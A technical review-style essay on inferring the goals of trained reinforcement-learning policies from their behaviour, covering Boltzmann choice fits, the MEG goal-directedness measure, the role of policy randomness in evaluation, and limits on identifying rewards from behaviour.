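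A stricter test is whether the rule predicts the shares of all three outcomes. Brown and Young measure the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares equal the observed ones. Predicting a third for each outcome gives an average error of 0.368, and using the best-fitting values for each agent reduces it to 0.092. Sampling noise in 100 independent runs would account for only about 0.01, so most of the remaining error is a departure from the rule.

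### Mazes in the mix

Differences between mazes may explain part of this departure. Each of a pair's 100 runs uses a different maze, with the agent and objects placed at random. When each maze is run only once, the rates combine sampling noise with the effects of layout.

Averaging over mazes also distorts the inferred values, even when the agent follows the Boltzmann rule exactly in every maze. Suppose an agent values A over B by 1, and the nearer object gains 3 on the same scale. The agent goes to A 98% of the time when A is nearer and 12% of the time when B is. If each is nearer in half the mazes, the agent goes to A 55% of the time overall, and applying the rule to that share gives a difference of only 0.20. Suppose the agent also values B over C by 1, and so A over C by 2. Its overall share for A over C is then 63%, but adding the two inferred differences of 0.20 predicts 60%, so the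 pooled rates don't fit the rule.

Brown and Young don't state whether their agents sampled their actions during testing or always took the most probable one. They trained with Stable-Baselines3, which by default takes the most probable action during evaluation. If they used that setting, every rate between 0 and 100% comes from differences between the mazes. The scores would still summarise what the agents do across mazes, but they would not measure noise in the policy.

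### Predicting preferences from training

Once each object has a score, we can ask what explains the scores. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

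They then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They added 190 agents trained with distractors, for a total of 298. In the model, an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, measured relative to reaching nothing. The model simulates training on a goal object by gradually changing these values to increase

J = P + τ·h(P), with P = exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)),

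where P is the chance of reaching the goal, h is the entropy of that chance and τ is the size of an entropy bonus. The derivative of J with respect to P is 1 + τ·ln[(1 − P)/P], which equals 1 − τv, so the simulated training stops when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a fully trained agent values its goal at 1.43 and reaches it 81% of the time when no distractor is present. That is close to the 80/20 example above.

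The stopping point also explains why earlier training can block later learning. If an agent already values red and then trains on a red cross, the object's value starts close to 1.43, so the value of crosses can rise only a little. Brown and Young also saw this blocking in the real agents.

The table gives the average error of several versions, each fitted to all the data.

| Prediction of an agent's choices | Fitted numbers | Average error |
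| --- | --- | --- |
| One third for each outcome | 0 | 0.368 |
| From the last training stage only | 57 | 0.204 |
| From all stages, ignoring their order | 57 | 0.153 |
| From all stages in order | 57 | 0.151 |
| Values fitted to each agent's own choices | 7,152 | 0.092 |

Training history clearly helps the model's predictions, but the order of that history adds almost nothing on average. Order helped more when Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and predicted those with two, reducing the error from 0.202 to 0.185. The full model predicts the direction of preference in 87.7% of pairs, or 79% when only runs that reached one of the two objects are counted. Each agent comes from a single training seed, so some of the model's error may come from differences between seeds.

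### Measuring how strongly a policy pursues a goal

Fitted values show which of several goals a policy prefers, but a set of values always comes out of the fit, even for a policy that moves at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number for how well a goal explains behaviour at all. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy and a candidate utility function U,

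MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln P(β) − ln(1/k)].

Here P(β) is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent pursuing U would take the action the policy took, k is the number of available actions, and β is 1/T. An agent with a higher β chooses the best action more reliably. The sum is over the decisions in a run, and the average is over the policy's runs. MEG measures how much better the goal predicts the policy's actions than a uniform guess does.

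"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that moves towards cheese with probability 0.8, where cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The β that best fits the mouse's behaviour satisfies exp(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

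The algorithm fits the temperature, so the observer doesn't have to pick it. MacDermott and colleagues show that the gradient of the prediction with respect to β is the policy's expected utility minus the model's. The algorithm raises β when the policy's expected utility is higher and lowers β when the model's is higher, until the two are equal. Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant, because doubling U halves the best β.

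A uniformly random policy scores zero. When β = 0, the model is also uniform, so every term in the sum is zero. No other β gives a higher score, because no distribution predicts random draws better on average than the one that produced them. MEG is never negative, because β = 0 is always available. But β can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

MEG helps with slight leans, which become statistically significant with enough runs but hardly amount to goals. With the corridor's two arms as the options, the 55/45 choice at the fork scores 0.005 out of a possible 0.69.

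The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent crosses from the top left to a goal worth 10 points at the top right. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff along the top edge and 1 point for every other square, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. MacDermott and colleagues took an optimal policy and versions of it that acted randomly a fixed share of the time, and scored each against both the true reward and the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find.

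| Share of random actions | MEG, true reward | MEG, best-fitting utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (optimal) | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to a region running up to four squares along two edges. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. The best-fitting utility still scored between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the region, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does, which makes this narrower outcome the better candidate for its behavioural goal.

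### Criticisms of the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze without cheese, every policy scores zero for cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering at random. The same may happen if a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it moves. These cases are weak objections to MEG if it measures evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. When no move can bring the mouse any cheese, a score of zero means only that its moves give no evidence of that goal, and the mouse may still have it.

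Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. Each version is a different utility function, and if they all predict the same behaviour in the tested mazes, they get the same score. Brown and Young's 24 objects show how an experimenter can narrow this down, by testing whether an agent trained on a red cross also goes to green crosses or red rings, but someone has to think of the alternatives first. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the framework assumes a single agent. Two mice that react to each other's moves create circular dependencies, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

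MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge related limits. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to take exactly the actions it takes, so the result depends on which variables the observer allows as goals. MEG also describes only the situations in which the policy ran, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. A high score for cheese in the training mazes therefore does little to rule out goal misgeneralisation, since the corner may score just as high there.

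### One temperature for a whole policy

One objection to all these methods is that a single temperature can't describe a policy that is consistent in some states and random in others. This can matter a lot, as in CliffWorld, where the score for the true reward falls from 37.8 to 2.4, a loss of 94%, when a tenth of the actions are random. The randomness alone doesn't explain a loss this large. If there are four moves and the random ones are uniform, a model using the policy's exact probabilities would keep about 75% of the score.

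The likely reason is that, under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes are rarer when they lose more utility. A policy with a fixed share of random actions steps towards the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. A Boltzmann agent with a high β would almost never step towards the cliff, so the fit has to lower β, and the model then predicts more mistakes everywhere. The best-fitting utility avoids this problem by changing how much utility the mistakes lose, and it still scores 26.1. A low MEG can therefore mean that the policy's noise doesn't follow the Boltzmann rule, even if the policy is pursuing exactly the goal in question.

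Suppose a policy takes the better option 99% of the time at one junction and 50% of the time at another. If the observer assumes that the same amount is at stake at both, the best single temperature predicts 74.5% at each, and MEG is 0.25. With a separate temperature for each junction, MEG would be 0.64. The usual reply is that the observer can keep one temperature and let the stakes differ, with a value difference of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 at the first junction and zero at the second. This fits perfectly and is often the natural reading, since a policy gains nothing by choosing consistently between options of equal value.

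That reply fails when the stakes are the same and the noise still changes. Arghal and colleagues tested their language model on 300 grids of various sizes, with ten runs in each. They kept the goal the same and the sampling temperature at 0.7, but the model's moves became more random as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, and it took the best move less often. Anyone fitting a choice model with a single temperature to these runs would have to conclude that the agent cares less about the goal in a crowded grid, when the more plausible explanation is that it finds the route harder to work out. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate motivation from ability by first measuring what an agent can do and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

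The language model reasons in text before it names a move, and by the end of the reasoning it gives one move a probability close to 1. Because the randomness comes from sampling the reasoning, reading that final probability directly doesn't show how often the model would choose each move across runs. Arghal and colleagues therefore had to estimate the move probabilities by counting moves over repeated runs.

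An experimenter can let the temperature depend on the situation, for example by making it a function of maze size or distance to the goal. This is reasonable as long as the function is simple. If the temperature and the values are both free in every situation, the rule can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing, and there are proofs that behaviour alone can't determine how much of it to attribute to the goal and how much to noise. The experimenter can test the function as Brown and Young tested their scores, by fitting on some choices and predicting others. A temperature that varies with maze size is justified if it predicts choices in new mazes better than a constant one does.

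## Whether the randomness is error or part of the strategy

Evaluating a policy deterministically means assuming that switching off the randomness only removes noise. If the randomness helps the agent reach its goal, switching it off creates a different and less capable agent, whose runs are poor evidence about the original. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that it is common, both with language models and in deep reinforcement learning, to train a random policy and then test or deploy a deterministic, "greedified" version.

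At least three things could make randomness part of a policy's strategy. Training may reward the policy for spreading out its choices, it may be unable to tell two places apart, or it may be in a level unlike those it trained on.

### An entropy bonus

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, action a earns r(a), and training adds a bonus of T times the entropy. The agent then maximises

Σ p(a)·r(a) − T·Σ p(a)·ln p(a), subject to Σ p(a) = 1.

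With a multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

r(a) − T·(ln p(a) + 1) + λ = 0, so p(a) = exp(r(a)/T)/Σ exp(r(b)/T).

The best policy is therefore random even if the agent has only one goal. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), which is 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and over 99.99% at T = 0.1. This is the Boltzmann rule, but here it follows from the training objective rather than from an assumption about how agents choose.

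This randomness doesn't help the agent reach its goal. At T = 1, the agent takes the worse action 27% of the time, which loses it 0.27 points of reward on average. The bonus makes up for this loss only during training. Evaluating the policy deterministically avoids the loss.

But deterministic evaluation can also exaggerate a side effect of the entropy bonus. Some algorithms also count the entropy of future choices, which makes places with more options more valuable. Suppose there are three equally good routes, as in Ziebart and colleagues' example, and two lead to one object while the third leads to another. Such an agent heads for the first object two-thirds of the time, even if it values both objects equally. If it always takes the most probable action, it heads for the first object every time.

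The entropy bonus is often too small to explain much of the randomness. For *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) used PPO with a bonus of T = 0.01 to train networks on ProcGen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels that includes CoinRun and Heist. With that bonus, an 80/20 choice is optimal only if the two actions differ in value by 0.014. Yet the Heist networks had 95% of the maximum entropy, in a game where completing a level earns 10 points. The comparison is rough, because about a third of that entropy came from choices between outputs with identical effects, and PPO code often rescales values before applying the bonus. Still, much of the randomness probably remained because the networks hadn't finished learning.

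### Two corridors that look the same

An agent without memory may need randomness to reach its goal. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) with an example equivalent to two identical-looking corridors, one with its exit on the left and the other with its exit on the right. Taking the exit earns R points and leads to the other corridor, while going the wrong way loses R points and leaves the agent where it was.

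Without memory, the agent has to use the same probabilities in both corridors. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, always going left returns −8 at best, because the agent earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Going left or right with equal probability returns 0 on average. An agent with memory can alternate between left and right, which returns at least 8 because it loses R at most once and earns R at all the other steps. An agent that could see which corridor it was in would get 10.

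Suppose training leaves the random agent with a 0.51 probability of going left. Deterministic evaluation always picks the most likely action, so the agent walks into a wall until time runs out, and an observer might conclude that it can't find exits or even that it is aiming for the wall. When its actions are sampled, it goes through one exit after another.

Memory usually works better than randomness when information is hidden. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) found in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* that memory is effective in helping agents perform new tasks when they see only part of their situation. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied rarely has to deal with hidden information, because it sees the whole maze at every step.

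### Unfamiliar levels

An agent can lack information it needs even when it can see everything in a level. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent trained on a limited number of levels has seen too little to work out the right action in every new one. Many possible environments fit its experience, and it doesn't know which of them it is in. The environment stays the same for the whole episode, just as the exit in the corridor stays on the same side.

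One way to model an agent's uncertainty about its environment is to draw an environment at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that reflect what the agent could have learned in training. The agent sees its current situation but not which environment it is in. If the initial assumptions about possible environments are right, a policy's average return in this model equals its expected return at test time. The best policy usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory often randomizes its actions.

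Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and chooses its type from ten labels. If it guesses wrong, it loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated its wrong guess until time ran out. A version that guessed at random after a first mistake did better, as did one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, so training did not favor the better strategies.

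The best memoryless policy for this game has a simple formula. Let p(y) be the probability that label y is correct, given what the agent has learned, and π(y) the probability that the agent guesses it. If y is correct, the agent makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average. The task is therefore to minimise

Σ p(y)/π(y), subject to Σ π(y) = 1.

Setting the derivatives to zero makes p(y)/π(y)² the same for every label, so π(y) is proportional to √p(y). The table shows the result for two labels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

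| Strategy | Chance of guessing the likelier label | Average wrong guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess the likelier label | 100% | 4.0 |
| Guess each label equally often | 50% | 1.0 |
| Match the probabilities | 80% | 1.0 |
| Square-root rule | 67% | 0.8 |
| Remember and eliminate | 100% on the first try | 0.2 |

This creates a problem for anyone who infers preferences from choices. An agent that follows the square-root rule picks one option twice as often as the other. Its only goal is to name the picture correctly, and it splits its choices 2 to 1 because it is unsure of the answer. Someone who applied the Boltzmann rule at temperature 1 would instead infer that the agent values the first option 0.69 more than the second. In a maze, a policy that splits its choices between two paths could likewise be unsure which one leads to the cheese.

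### Useful randomness is not always learned

By this argument, randomness can help in unfamiliar levels, but ordinary training may not produce the right kind. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding noise everywhere can fail badly. In one of their examples, an agent goes left or right at each of a series of forks, with the reward at either the far left or the far right end. Reaching the wrong end sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going in the same direction. With ten forks, it finds the reward on half its attempts. If it also turned the wrong way 10% of the time at each later fork, it would succeed on only 19%.

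Their algorithm, LEEP, is designed to produce randomness where the agent is uncertain. It trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. It is therefore nearly deterministic when the four confidently agree and more random when they disagree.

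After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three ProcGen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, which didn't happen with LEEP. These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of the randomness. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO on Maze, though by less, so some of the gain comes from combining several policies.

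*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) proposes a related method in which the agent explores only when the members of an ensemble disagree about the next action. The agent performs well across ProcGen, but the paper warns that exploration at test time needs limits where one wrong action could be disastrous.

### Policies that get stuck

In a level where nothing moves unless the agent does, a deterministic agent without memory takes the same action every time it returns to the same situation. Once it enters a loop, it stays there until time runs out.

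In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained DQN agents on two levels of GoldDigger, a game about collecting jewels and avoiding monsters, then tested them on altered versions. One alteration added a wall that trapped the player in a corner. Their main DQN agent averaged −1.2 points over 20 runs of this level when it always took the action with the highest estimated value. When it sometimes took other actions, it escaped and averaged 105.8. An agent that moved entirely at random averaged 9.3, so randomness alone doesn't explain the higher score.

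On the original level, without the wall, the same agent averaged 129.1 deterministically and 110.8 with random actions. The randomness helped only when the level changed.

But Hu and colleagues added this randomness during testing, so the network hadn't learned it. They turned DQN's value estimates into probabilities with a formula that made the best-rated action about 20 times as likely as the worst-rated one. The case shows that randomness can help a trapped agent escape, but it isn't evidence that training produced randomness for that purpose.

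Keshari gives more direct evidence, because PPO networks produce their own action probabilities. He trained six networks on each of eight ProcGen games and tested them on 100 new levels, both by sampling actions and by always taking the most probable one. He also measured how well a player that moves at random scores. The table shows six of the games.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
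| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

The Miner networks did about five times as well as random play when they sampled their actions, but all six did worse than random play when they didn't. The Heist policies completed about 29% of levels when they sampled their actions and 5% when they were evaluated deterministically, but random play completed about 32%. The sampled Heist policies may therefore have learned nothing that carries over to new levels, and their randomness is no evidence of a strategy.

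One possible explanation is that these networks, like the maze network, split some actions between several outputs. Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent outputs before choosing an action. Scores didn't improve in Miner, Heist or CoinRun, which makes it more likely that the policies were getting stuck, though he doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

Unfamiliar levels can't be the whole explanation either. Without sampling, the Miner networks' score on their training levels fell from 7.48 to 1.21, a loss of 84%, compared with 90% on new levels. For Heist, the losses were 74% on training levels and 84% on new ones. If the randomness came mainly from uncertainty about new levels, removing it should have lowered scores much less on familiar levels. However, Keshari trained these networks for 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million, so they may have been uncertain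 on all levels.

### When noise hurts

All six FruitBot networks and five of the six BossFight networks scored higher when they acted deterministically. Hu and colleagues also found that their DQN agents won more often when they always took the best-rated action in TreasureKeeper, a game about surviving and protecting treasure from monsters.

Removing the randomness raised the FruitBot network's score by 13% and cut the Miner network's score by 90%. The amount of randomness doesn't explain this difference, because the two networks had almost the same entropy (2.08 for FruitBot and 2.09 for Miner). The entropies were still close after Keshari merged outputs with the same effect (0.70 and 0.72).

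The rules of the games may be a better explanation. FruitBot scrolls forward whatever the player does, so a policy can't stay stuck in one place, and a random swerve can hit a wall. In Miner, Heist and CoinRun, a policy that walks into a wall usually faces the same wall at the next step, and a random move is often the only way out. Noise should therefore help when an agent without memory can get stuck and try again, and hurt when the situation changes by itself or mistakes are fatal. The five games with clear differences fit this explanation, but they are too few to test it.

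Evidence from other systems is mixed:

- *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) compared both kinds of evaluation on Atari games. Sampling was usually slightly better on measures that combine the games, but the results varied from game to game and were too few to be conclusive.
- *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) tested language models on mathematics problems. Raising the temperature often improved models trained by reinforcement learning, but steadily worsened models trained to make their own outputs less random.
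- *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training a language model at a very low temperature improved its success on a single attempt but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts.

The last result fits the idea that randomness is more useful when an agent gets more than one try.

### A temperature sweep

To find out what the randomness does in a particular policy, an experimenter can run it in the same mazes under four kinds of conditions:

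- normal sampling, at T = 1
- sampling at several lower temperatures, such as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.25
- the most probable action every time
- the most probable action, with occasional moves chosen uniformly at random

Intermediate temperatures matter because lowering the temperature removes clear mistakes faster than it removes the randomness in close decisions. At T = 0.5, an action with a probability of 0.9 rises to 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.55 rises only to 0.60. A policy may therefore do best at a temperature between 0 and 1. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) reports that T = 0.5 worked best in most cases, while T = 0 often lowered the score.

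Adding uniform noise tests whether any randomness would work as well as sampling from the policy's own probabilities. For a fair comparison, the policy should depart from its most probable action equally often in both conditions. If it does so on 12% of steps under normal sampling and there are four possible moves, the experimenter should replace 16% of the most probable actions with random moves, because a quarter of the random moves will match the most probable action.

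The ten-fork example shows how much the source of the noise can matter. Suppose the best memoryless policy slightly favours left at the first fork. When it samples its actions, it reaches each end on about half its attempts, and about one move in twenty differs from the most probable action. If it always takes the most probable action, it never reaches the right-hand end. If the experimenter then reverses 5% of those moves at random, it reaches the left-hand end on 60% of attempts and the right-hand end on only 3%.

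For each run, the experimenter should record not only the score but also which object the policy reached, how long it took and whether it ran out of time. The results can then distinguish several cases:

- If the policy reaches the same objects in the same proportions under every condition, the randomness has little bearing on its goal, and deterministic evaluation is safe.
- If it gets stuck at low temperatures and uniform noise frees it, the randomness is useful but nonspecific. Runs with a little uniform noise are then a better guide to the goal than deterministic ones.
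- If only the policy's own randomness restores its normal behaviour, the pattern of its probabilities matters, and deterministic evaluation is studying a different agent.
- If it never gets stuck but moves from one object to the other as the temperature falls, as in the corridor with two arms, the sweep has found a real dependence on noise without showing which object the policy prefers.

Repeating the sweep in training mazes would test Ghosh and colleagues' explanation. If the randomness compensates for unfamiliarity, removing it should do little harm there. Keshari's comparison covers only the two ends of the temperature range and measures scores, not choices between objects.

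The sweep needs no sampling for a network like the one Mini and colleagues studied. One forward pass per square gives the action probabilities for every condition, and the experimenter can compute exact arrival rates from them as before.

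## Whether behaviour alone can separate goal from noise

A temperature sweep shows how a policy's behaviour changes when an experimenter changes its randomness, but not how much of the original behaviour was noise. More rollouts would not necessarily resolve this, because an observer who could watch a policy forever would learn all its action probabilities exactly but could still be wrong about its goal.

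### Strong preferences or little noise

The Boltzmann rule divides differences in value by the temperature, so doubling both leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. An 80/20 choice therefore fits a value difference of 1.39 at a temperature of 1, 2.77 at a temperature of 2, or 0.14 at a temperature of 0.1. No number of runs can show whether the policy assigns A a much higher value and chooses with a lot of noise, or assigns it a slightly higher value and chooses with little noise.

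If a policy's temperature is constant, its choice rates can be used to compare the sizes of its value differences. If it picks a gem over a line 80% of the time and the line over a key 60% of the time, the difference in value between the gem and the line is 3.4 times the difference between the line and the key, at any temperature. This doesn't work across policies, because a policy that picks the gem 80% of the time may value it more than a policy that picks it 60% of the time, or it may just be less noisy.

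The factors also cancel if they are negative. If we reverse the sign of every value and of the temperature, the rule describes an agent that dislikes the gem but tends to pick whatever it likes least, so it still goes to the gem 80% of the time.

### Five explanations for the same moves

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is much more general. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both. Take a policy that walks to the cheese in most mazes and to the corner in a few. At least five pairs fit it perfectly:

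| What the policy values | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Cheese | Plans well, but makes mistakes in some mazes |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of moves, one for each situation |
| Making exactly the moves it makes | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Not making those moves | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| Avoiding cheese | Plans for the opposite of what it values, with the same mistakes |

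Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner maps that function to that policy. Watching the policy in more mazes doesn't help, since the planner can also produce the policy's behaviour there.

Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, but a similar trick works for sampled ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities is a reward function that always fits. At the fork in the corridor, this makes the near arm worth ln 0.45 = −0.80 and the far arm worth ln 0.55 = −0.60. At temperature 1, the Boltzmann rule turns these values back into 0.45 and 0.55. This reward fits perfectly but contains no information about objects. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives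 every action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward plus an entropy bonus, and that this reward need not be the agent's own.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, a little extra code can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy's moves, and a little more can turn those moves into any of the three middle rows of the table. The programs for those three pairs are therefore never much longer than the program for the simplest one. The last row needs only two more minus signs than the first, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

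The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons mostly concern people, whose biases take a lot of information to describe. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A maze policy may have fewer such quirks, in which case the sensible pair could be about as simple as the absurd ones.

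All five rows predict the same moves, so choosing the wrong one does no harm if the only aim is to predict what this policy does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that when several accounts of an agent's beliefs and goals predict the same behaviour, there may be no fact about which is right. The choice matters when the policy changes. Training that improves the policy's planning should make the trips to the corner rarer if they are mistakes, but it could make the policy better at reaching the corner if that is its goal in those mazes.

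Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that no amount of behaviour can supply. They note that people already share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. Someone studying a trained network also knows how it was trained, and an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely would probably not produce a planner that works against its own goal. That is a good reason to reject the last row, but it depends on knowing about the training as well as the policy's behaviour.

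### Recovering rewards when the noise is known

One such assumption is that the noise has a known form. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus, counting the entropy of future choices as well. They also take the temperature T, the discount factor γ and the effects of every action as known. Write v(s) for the long-run value of being in situation s. The agent then takes action a with probability

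π(a|s) = exp([r(s, a) + γ·v̄(s, a) − v(s)]/T),

where r is the reward and v̄(s, a) is the average value of the situations that a can lead to. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = T·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·v̄(s, a).

The policy determines only the first term. Cao and colleagues prove that v can take any values, and that each choice gives a different reward function with the same policy. A maze with 100 open squares and four moves has 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and the other 100 are the unknown values of v.

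Economists studying how people make a series of choices found this limit earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis from finite sets of situations and actions to continuous ones, where the problem also arises.

For example, a policy with temperature T = 1 and discount factor γ = 0.9 might turn left at a junction 80% of the time. Each turn leads to a room where the policy collects a reward one step later, and then the run ends. The policy may be aiming at a reward for the turn itself, which is ln 4 = 1.39 higher for left than for right. Or the turns may be equally rewarded, and the policy may be aiming at the reward in the left-hand room, which is 1.39/0.9 = 1.54 higher than in the right-hand room. Runs at this junction fit both explanations equally well.

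Changing the maze can show whether the policy's goal is the turn itself or what is in the room. Suppose the experimenter puts a long passage in front of each room, so that both payoffs arrive ten steps after the turn instead of one, and the policy can only walk forwards. If the goal is the turn, the policy still turns left 80% of the time, but if the goal is what is in the room, the preference shrinks to 1.54 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.54 and the policy turns left only 63% of the time.

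Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If two agents have the same reward function but sufficiently different environments or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The answer is stable only if the two settings differ enough. In the example, about 110 runs of each layout would usually reveal the drop from 80% to 63%. If the payoffs arrived only one step later, the drop would be to 78%, and finding it would take nearly 5,000 runs of each. The theorem also assumes T is known, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't tell a strong preference from weak noise.

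An experimenter usually can't adjust a trained network's discount factor, and training a second network with a different discount factor may produce a different goal. Changing the maze is more practical. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this efficiently for an agent that always acts optimally. They set aside differences that don't affect behaviour, such as multiplying every reward by 2, and choose environments that remove the remaining ambiguity. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the precision required.

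Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions behind this result, which are that the agent sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments. The last assumption is reasonable for mazes, but the other three are doubtful for trained networks. Perfect generalisation is especially doubtful because a policy's behaviour is least reliable in unfamiliar mazes.

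Ambiguity is harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer to the question at hand, which is the test Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the junction example, both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original maze, so an observer needn't choose between them unless they want to know what happens with longer passages.

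### Wrong assumptions about the noise

Nobody knows the exact form of a network's noise. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes about it are harmless. They compare three models of choice: perfect choice, the Boltzmann rule and the entropy-bonus model that Cao and colleagues use. They ask when an observer with unlimited data but the wrong model still infers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test is whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly.

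| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if every action is possible and the best actions are always the most probable | Wrong temperature only |
| Entropy bonus, including future choices | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. Fitting the Boltzmann rule can also work despite much larger mistakes. For example, a policy that takes its best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise doesn't follow the rule. An observer who fits the rule to the policy's exact probabilities will still identify its best actions, but will get the strengths of its preferences wrong.

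This protection disappears when the most probable action isn't the best one, as can happen with an agent whose entropy bonus also counts future choices. Suppose two routes lead to a gem and one leads to a line, all equally long, and the line is worth 0.3 more than the gem. At temperature 1, such an agent goes to the gem 2/(2 + exp(0.3)) = 60% of the time. An observer who fits the Boltzmann rule would conclude that it prefers the gem.

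None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a policy with γ = 0.9 can reach an object worth 1 in two steps or an object worth 1.5 in ten. Discounting reduces these values to 0.81 and 0.52, so the policy usually goes to the nearer object. An observer who assumes no discounting will infer that the nearer object is worth more, even though the policy would usually go to the other object if both were two steps away.

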